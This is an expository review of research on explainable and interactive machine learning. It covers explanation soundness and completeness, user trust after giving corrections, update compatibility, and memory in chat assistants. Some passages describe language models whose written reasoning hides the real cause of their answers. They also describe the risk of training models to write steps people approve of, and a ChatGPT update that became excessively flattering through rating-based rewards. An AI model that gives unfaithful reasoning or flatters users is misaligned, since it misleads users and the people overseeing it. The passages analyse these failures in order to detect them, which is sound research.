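Barbiero and colleagues hold that concept bottleneck models satisfy the third symmetry by design because they use concepts from the person's vocabulary. The example of the two birds shows that this claim is too strong, since a value can be named after one of the person's concepts and still encode tail length. Taken strictly, the definition also excludes the leaky model that Espinosa Zarlenga defends, because that model's answers depend on unnamed values. But the definition allows for degrees, so one could say how far such a model falls short. It also assumes that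 designers already know how a particular person reasons, which is hard to find out in practice.

### Should explanations be sound or complete?

Designers often have to give up some accuracy or detail, so it helps to know which loss does more damage. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this with a song recommender. They define *soundness* as how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and *completeness* as how much of the system the explanation covers.

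The program chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight recommendations each, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the program had picked each song.

The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Moderately sound ones showed a single tree fitted to imitate the trees' vote, and the least sound showed a tree with only one question, such as how loud the song was. The most complete versions included all 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence and a diagram of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and left out the confidence and the diagram.

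| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best mental models, and generally the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly poor mental models |
| High | Low | Some of the worst mental models |
| Low | High | Second-best mental models on average, but the three lowest trust scores |

People with the most complete explanations named more of the features the program really used (5.5 against 4.3 on average) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). They were also more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. High soundness did make the explanations harder to follow. People puzzled over the real trees and expressed doubts or asked for more detail about twice as often. But some people who saw the one-question tree could tell that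 something was wrong, including one who couldn't understand why the program kept returning to loudness.

The ranking is tentative because each version had only four or five participants. The study also found that a complete explanation doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. Everyone received a full list of the features the program used, yet they all assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. An explanation can also be sound and complete but use words that people misunderstand. One feature was a "danceability" score from a music database, and a listener could easily take "danceability" to mean something other than what the score measures.

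An explanation can also be too long for people to read. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) reports a study in which participants predicted a model's output from explanations of different lengths and weighed simplicity against correctness. They preferred explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Bogani and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using only six concepts in their sparrow and email studies. The full collection of bird photographs has 312 concepts, so a model that used them all could give a faithful explanation, but few people would read all of it.

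### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write explanations in fluent sentences, which avoids the problem of long lists, but these explanations may not be faithful. When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, the written steps can influence the answer because the model processes them as part of its input. But the prompt can also influence the answer directly, without going through those steps. In a concept bottleneck model, the picture can influence the answer only through the concepts, unless the designers add another route.

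Researchers can check for omissions by adding something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose they ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a remark that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer on 40 questions and its written reasoning mentions the professor on 10 of them, the reasoning omits a likely cause in the other 30. Repeating the questions without the remark would show how many switches happen by chance. The test only detects influences that the researchers thought to add, so a good result wouldn't show that the reasoning is complete.

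Hewitt and colleagues point out that people accept each other's after-the-fact explanations without being able to check them, and that researchers might settle for machine explanations that are merely plausible or helpful. Settling for such explanations is risky in a learning loop, where a person who marks the third step of a solution as wrong is trying to change how the model reaches its answers. If that step had no influence on the answer, training on the mark may only teach the model to write steps that people approve of.

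### What follows for the four views

This lends some support to the view that labels are enough. A label's effect doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true, because nobody has to read an explanation. But labels alone leave the watermark problem unsolved.

The view that machines should use people's terms is the most vulnerable to false matches, because a familiar word makes them easy to overlook. Its supporters have to check what each value responds to, as well as how often it agrees with a label. Drawing on Marconato and colleagues' knobs, a designer could show the model pairs of pictures that differ only in tail length and see whether its value for "striped chest" changes.

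New words for machine concepts reduce the risk of misleading names, but their definitions can still be false or incomplete, as with Gemma's "lack". If the person and the machine both adapt, the person may discover a mismatch by making corrections and watching their effects. However, a value whose meaning drifts between corrections looks much like one that leaks information.

### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

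Marconato and colleagues think that only the concepts that appear in an explanation have to match human ones. People also communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. A model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones needs a reliable concept of red, but its concept of blue doesn't have to resemble a person's.

How good an explanation must be also depends on what the person will do with it. A heat map that highlights the corner of a horse photograph is a crude description of a neural network. It may be incomplete, and its scores may be wrong, but it is enough to make someone look in the corner, find the watermark and collect photographs of horses without one. The person can use these photographs to test the explanation instead of trusting it. If the classifier fails on them, the person was right to suspect that it relied on the watermark. If it doesn't, they have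 lost only a few hours.

The system can test a correction to a concept in a similar way before making it permanent. For example, it could apply the correction to 100 labelled pictures and show the person that it fixes 12 wrong answers and makes 3 correct ones wrong. Some of the pictures must lack the confound, since otherwise a good correction will look harmful.

A rejected loan applicant who is told that their salary was too low cannot make such a check. If the model actually rejected them because of their postcode, they may spend a year earning more and find out only when the bank refuses them again.

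## What happens after people give feedback

Someone who corrects a model in a learning loop soon sees the updated model, unlike the rejected loan applicant. They then judge whether the correction worked and decide what to do next. People often misjudge whether a correction worked, and even one that did can make the system harder to use.

### When to update, and how to undo it

A designer has to decide when the model should change. If it changes after every correction, a careless click takes effect immediately. If the system applies corrections in batches, developers can test them before release, but it is harder to tell what each correction did, as with the biochemists' protein groupings. Suppose a batch contains ten corrections whose effects add up. Seven raise accuracy by 1 point each, and three lower it by 2 points each. The person sees accuracy rise by 1 point but can't tell that undoing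 the three harmful corrections would raise it by another 6.

A correction is easy to undo when it changes one number, such as the weight of a word in EluciDebug. In a neural network, a correction changes many weights. The simplest way to undo it is to restore an earlier version of the network, which also removes everything the network has learned since.

The system should also tell people when it hasn't used their feedback. Otherwise, someone who sees no change can't tell whether the system ignored the correction, is waiting for the next batch, or applied it with no effect. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reviews research on human teams in which people lost trust when others asked for their input and then ignored it.

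### Can people tell whether an update helped?

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell if their feedback improved a system. In a game, 280 people watched an agent cross a grid where it could collect coloured balls worth different points and had to avoid lava. They marked moves they disagreed with and supplied better ones. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made strategies agreed most with the corrections so far. Each person went through five updates.

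A control group received every update automatically. The new strategy was better than the old one 74 per cent of the time on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65 per cent of the time when the researchers averaged its scores over 18 boards. So about a third of the updates brought no general improvement, although the researchers had made bad moves easy to spot.

The other groups saw the old and new strategies side by side and could reject the new one. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two strategies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who saw the board they had corrected.

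Yet people rated the corrected board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). It did help them judge whether the agent had improved on that board. But someone who checks only the case they corrected can easily miss damage elsewhere, such as the team meeting invitation that moves along with the baseball message.

Solomon and colleagues could easily find the most revealing board because they knew the scoring rule. A system that is still learning what its user wants has no such rule. It could show the situations in which its old and new versions behave most differently, but some of those differences won't matter to the user.

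### Does correcting a machine lower trust in it?

People may think less of a system after correcting it, even if it improves. In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, 153 people reviewed 90 images from a supposed face detector. The researchers had placed all the boxes around faces by hand, and everyone saw mistakes in 18 images. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

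Everyone said whether the system had marked the faces in each image correctly. About half also fixed its mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing new ones around missed faces. The researchers told this half that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so.

People who fixed boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether or not the system improved. The effects were modest. Fixing boxes accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

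Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes because fixing one takes longer than approving a correct answer. But the people who fixed boxes had also heard that the system was learning from them, so they may have expected more of it.

To separate these explanations, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan ran another version of the experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. Some people fixed boxes and others only judged them. Within each group, some heard that the system was learning, and others that researchers would look at their answers later. Two further experiments used a text classifier, also 80 per cent accurate, that labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each label. Some participants gave no feedback,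 some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also revised the list.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of more detailed correction | Perceived accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Face boxes | Lower trust and perceived accuracy | Varied with true accuracy |
| 2026, first | 107 | Face boxes | More negative view of how the system had changed | Fell |
| 2026, second | 144 | Topic words | None found | Rose |
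| 2026, third | 94 | Topic words | None found | Rose |

In the first 2026 experiment, telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people had expected more, because those who were told this weren't very convinced. They rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7, only slightly above neutral.

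According to the paper's abstract, correcting boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but this experiment doesn't fully support that. The effect on perceived accuracy was just short of statistically significant, and there was no significant effect on trust. The experiment also wasn't an independent replication, because two of its four groups came from the 2020 data.

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting words did no harm because the task is more subjective than detecting faces. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so fixing it feels like cleaning up after a faulty machine. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best indicate a topic, so changing the list may feel more like bringing the system closer to their own judgment.

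They acknowledge that the experiments can't establish this, because the tasks differed in other ways too. Only the text classifier gave reasons. People also fixed boxes only when the system was wrong, but could revise the word list even when the classifier's label was right. Revising words may therefore have drawn less attention to the mistakes, which would explain the results even if subjectivity played no part.

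The text classifier's apparent improvement also needs another explanation, because people who had no way to give feedback saw it too. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning, which could have happened to anyone who saw its word lists.

### Explanations without a way to respond

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of 180 people each that varied explanations and feedback independently. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had labelled as about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. Within each half, some people gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the label, and some named three words the classifier should use.

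In the first study, the classifier was 76.5 per cent accurate on test emails. Participants then said whether they would feel frustrated using it to sort their boss's emails. The table shows how many agreed:

| | No feedback | Labels | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations raised frustration and feedback lowered it, so people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated. However, the study found no significant interaction between the two effects. Explanations also frustrated people who could give feedback, apparently because the explanations exposed the classifier's poor reasoning. Being able to correct the classifier offset this frustration but didn't remove its cause.

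Naming important words raised trust but lowered people's ratings of the classifier's accuracy, compared with giving no feedback. This counts somewhat against the subjectivity explanation, since this is the kind of task that was supposed to avoid the negative effect.

In the second study, which used a classifier with 94.4 per cent accuracy, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But among people who saw no explanations, those who had to give feedback by naming words trusted the classifier less than those who gave none. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore recommend offering explanations and detailed feedback together.

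The researchers applied the feedback only after the study. Naming words raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 86.2 per cent on average, and labels raised it to 83.6 per cent. Seeing explanations changed these averages by less than 0.2 points. In this task, explanations affected how people felt about the classifier much more than how well they taught it.

Many people also expected the classifier to improve by itself. In the first study, 53 per cent of those who gave no feedback thought it would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13 per cent said it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that "these programs get better as they function". Someone who believes this may see no reason to check whether a correction worked, so designers need to say when a system isn't learning.

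### How a better model can make a worse team

An update that makes a model more accurate can still lead users to make mistakes, because they have learned when to trust the old model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

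Bansal and colleagues tested the problem with a game in which online workers looked for defective objects with help from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was initially right 80 per cent of the time, and workers could learn which objects it got wrong.

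Suppose Marvin is wrong about all 20 blue squares in a set of 100 objects and right about everything else. A worker who has learned this computes the blue squares and accepts the other 80 answers, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents. Two different updates could each raise Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent:

| Objects Marvin gets wrong | Accuracy | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
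| 20 blue squares (no update) | 80% | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| 15 of the blue squares, all small | 85% | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| 15 red circles | 85% | 20 cents | 340 cents |

After the last update, the worker still computes the answers for blue squares, which is now unnecessary, and still accepts Marvin's answers for red circles. The 65 right answers they accept earn 260 cents, but the 15 wrong ones cost 240 cents.

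In the experiment, the update came halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did worse after an update that introduced new mistakes than they would have if Marvin had never changed. They did better after an update that only removed mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 80/80 = 1 if Marvin's remaining mistakes are all on small blue squares, and 65/80 = 0.81 if they are on red circles.

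Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The classifiers trained on more cases were better, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new classifier was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right.

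Developers can reduce this problem by changing what training minimises:

L_c = L + λ · D

L is the usual prediction error, and D is the same error counted only on cases that the old model got right. If λ is 1, a new mistake on one of those cases counts twice as much as a mistake on a case that the old model got wrong. In the tests, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it considerably more.

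The penalty could also work against a person's correction, because it protects answers the old model got right for the wrong reason. A classifier that stops using the watermark may miss some horses it had identified only by the mark. A strong penalty on those new mistakes would push the classifier back towards using the watermark. In such cases, it may be better to accept the new mistakes and warn the user.

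Developers can't easily tell which cases to warn users about. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts which individual cases a language model update will break. Developers can still rerun old cases and show users where the answers have changed.

### Where a correction to a language model goes

Users can rarely compare a chat assistant before and after they correct it. The correction may affect only the current conversation, or the assistant may save it in notes for later ones. Developers may also use it to train a new model.

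A system may respond well to a correction at first but fail to apply it later. *PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational companion that responds to users' emotions. One participant told it that it was exaggerating the intensity of their feelings, and its language became calmer. Another participant clarified something, but the companion didn't apply the clarification later. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a participant reported that a companion understood a correction immediately but "later it would forget again". The paper recommends letting users inspect and edit what the assistant remembers, and linking each response to the memories behind it.

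The opposite mistake is to assume the assistant has forgotten something. According to *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some people think an assistant's memory lasts only one conversation and start a new chat to escape a flawed instruction. This won't work if the assistant has saved the instruction. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 of 20 participants knew that information could carry over between ChatGPT conversations, but only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

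Where the user makes a correction also matters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests personal agents that save users' claims in notes and later rely on those notes. Correcting the notes reduced later failures more than retracting a claim in conversation. Two rounds of correcting the notes cut the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent in one agent and from 36.5 to 30.9 per cent in another. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so a user who looked only at the notes might wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

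Ratings can affect other users as well. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 report that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. One contributing factor was a training reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who gave a rating could not have foreseen this effect, because the reward combined many people's ratings. The paper also examined 32 products that ask users for feedback on generative AI and found recurring problems, including unclear wording and feedback controls that were hard to find.

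### Training a system is different from overseeing it

The people who rated ChatGPT's answers helped train it, but that didn't give them control over what it said to anyone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that the phrase "human in the loop" often obscures this difference. They accept that interactive machine learning involves a real loop, in which people's feedback changes the system, but point out that the loop's purpose is learning and that it doesn't by itself provide oversight of the system's decisions.

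Suppose a loan officer corrects a model's explanations on Monday, and the bank retrains the model on Friday. Between those days, the model decides 500 applications by itself. The corrections may improve next week's decisions, but they won't help anyone the model wrongly rejected this week. To oversee those decisions, the officer would need to see them before they took effect, with enough time and information to judge them and the power to change them.

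Adding a person at that point doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They recommend asking whether the person is involved in training or decision-making and, for decision-making, what evidence there is that their involvement has any effect.

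Under the EU's data protection rules, as Wilson and colleagues describe them, certain rights to information and explanation apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Giving a person a nominal role in the decision could therefore remove some of an applicant's legal protection without giving the applicant a meaningful review.

Wilson and colleagues also say that decision systems that learn interactively are far from ready for use where the consequences are serious. That is only limited reassurance, because Cursor and OpenAI already train widely used products on users' reactions, and user feedback helped cause the problem in ChatGPT. To catch such a fault, someone has to examine the updated model's behaviour across many conversations and have the authority to withdraw the update.
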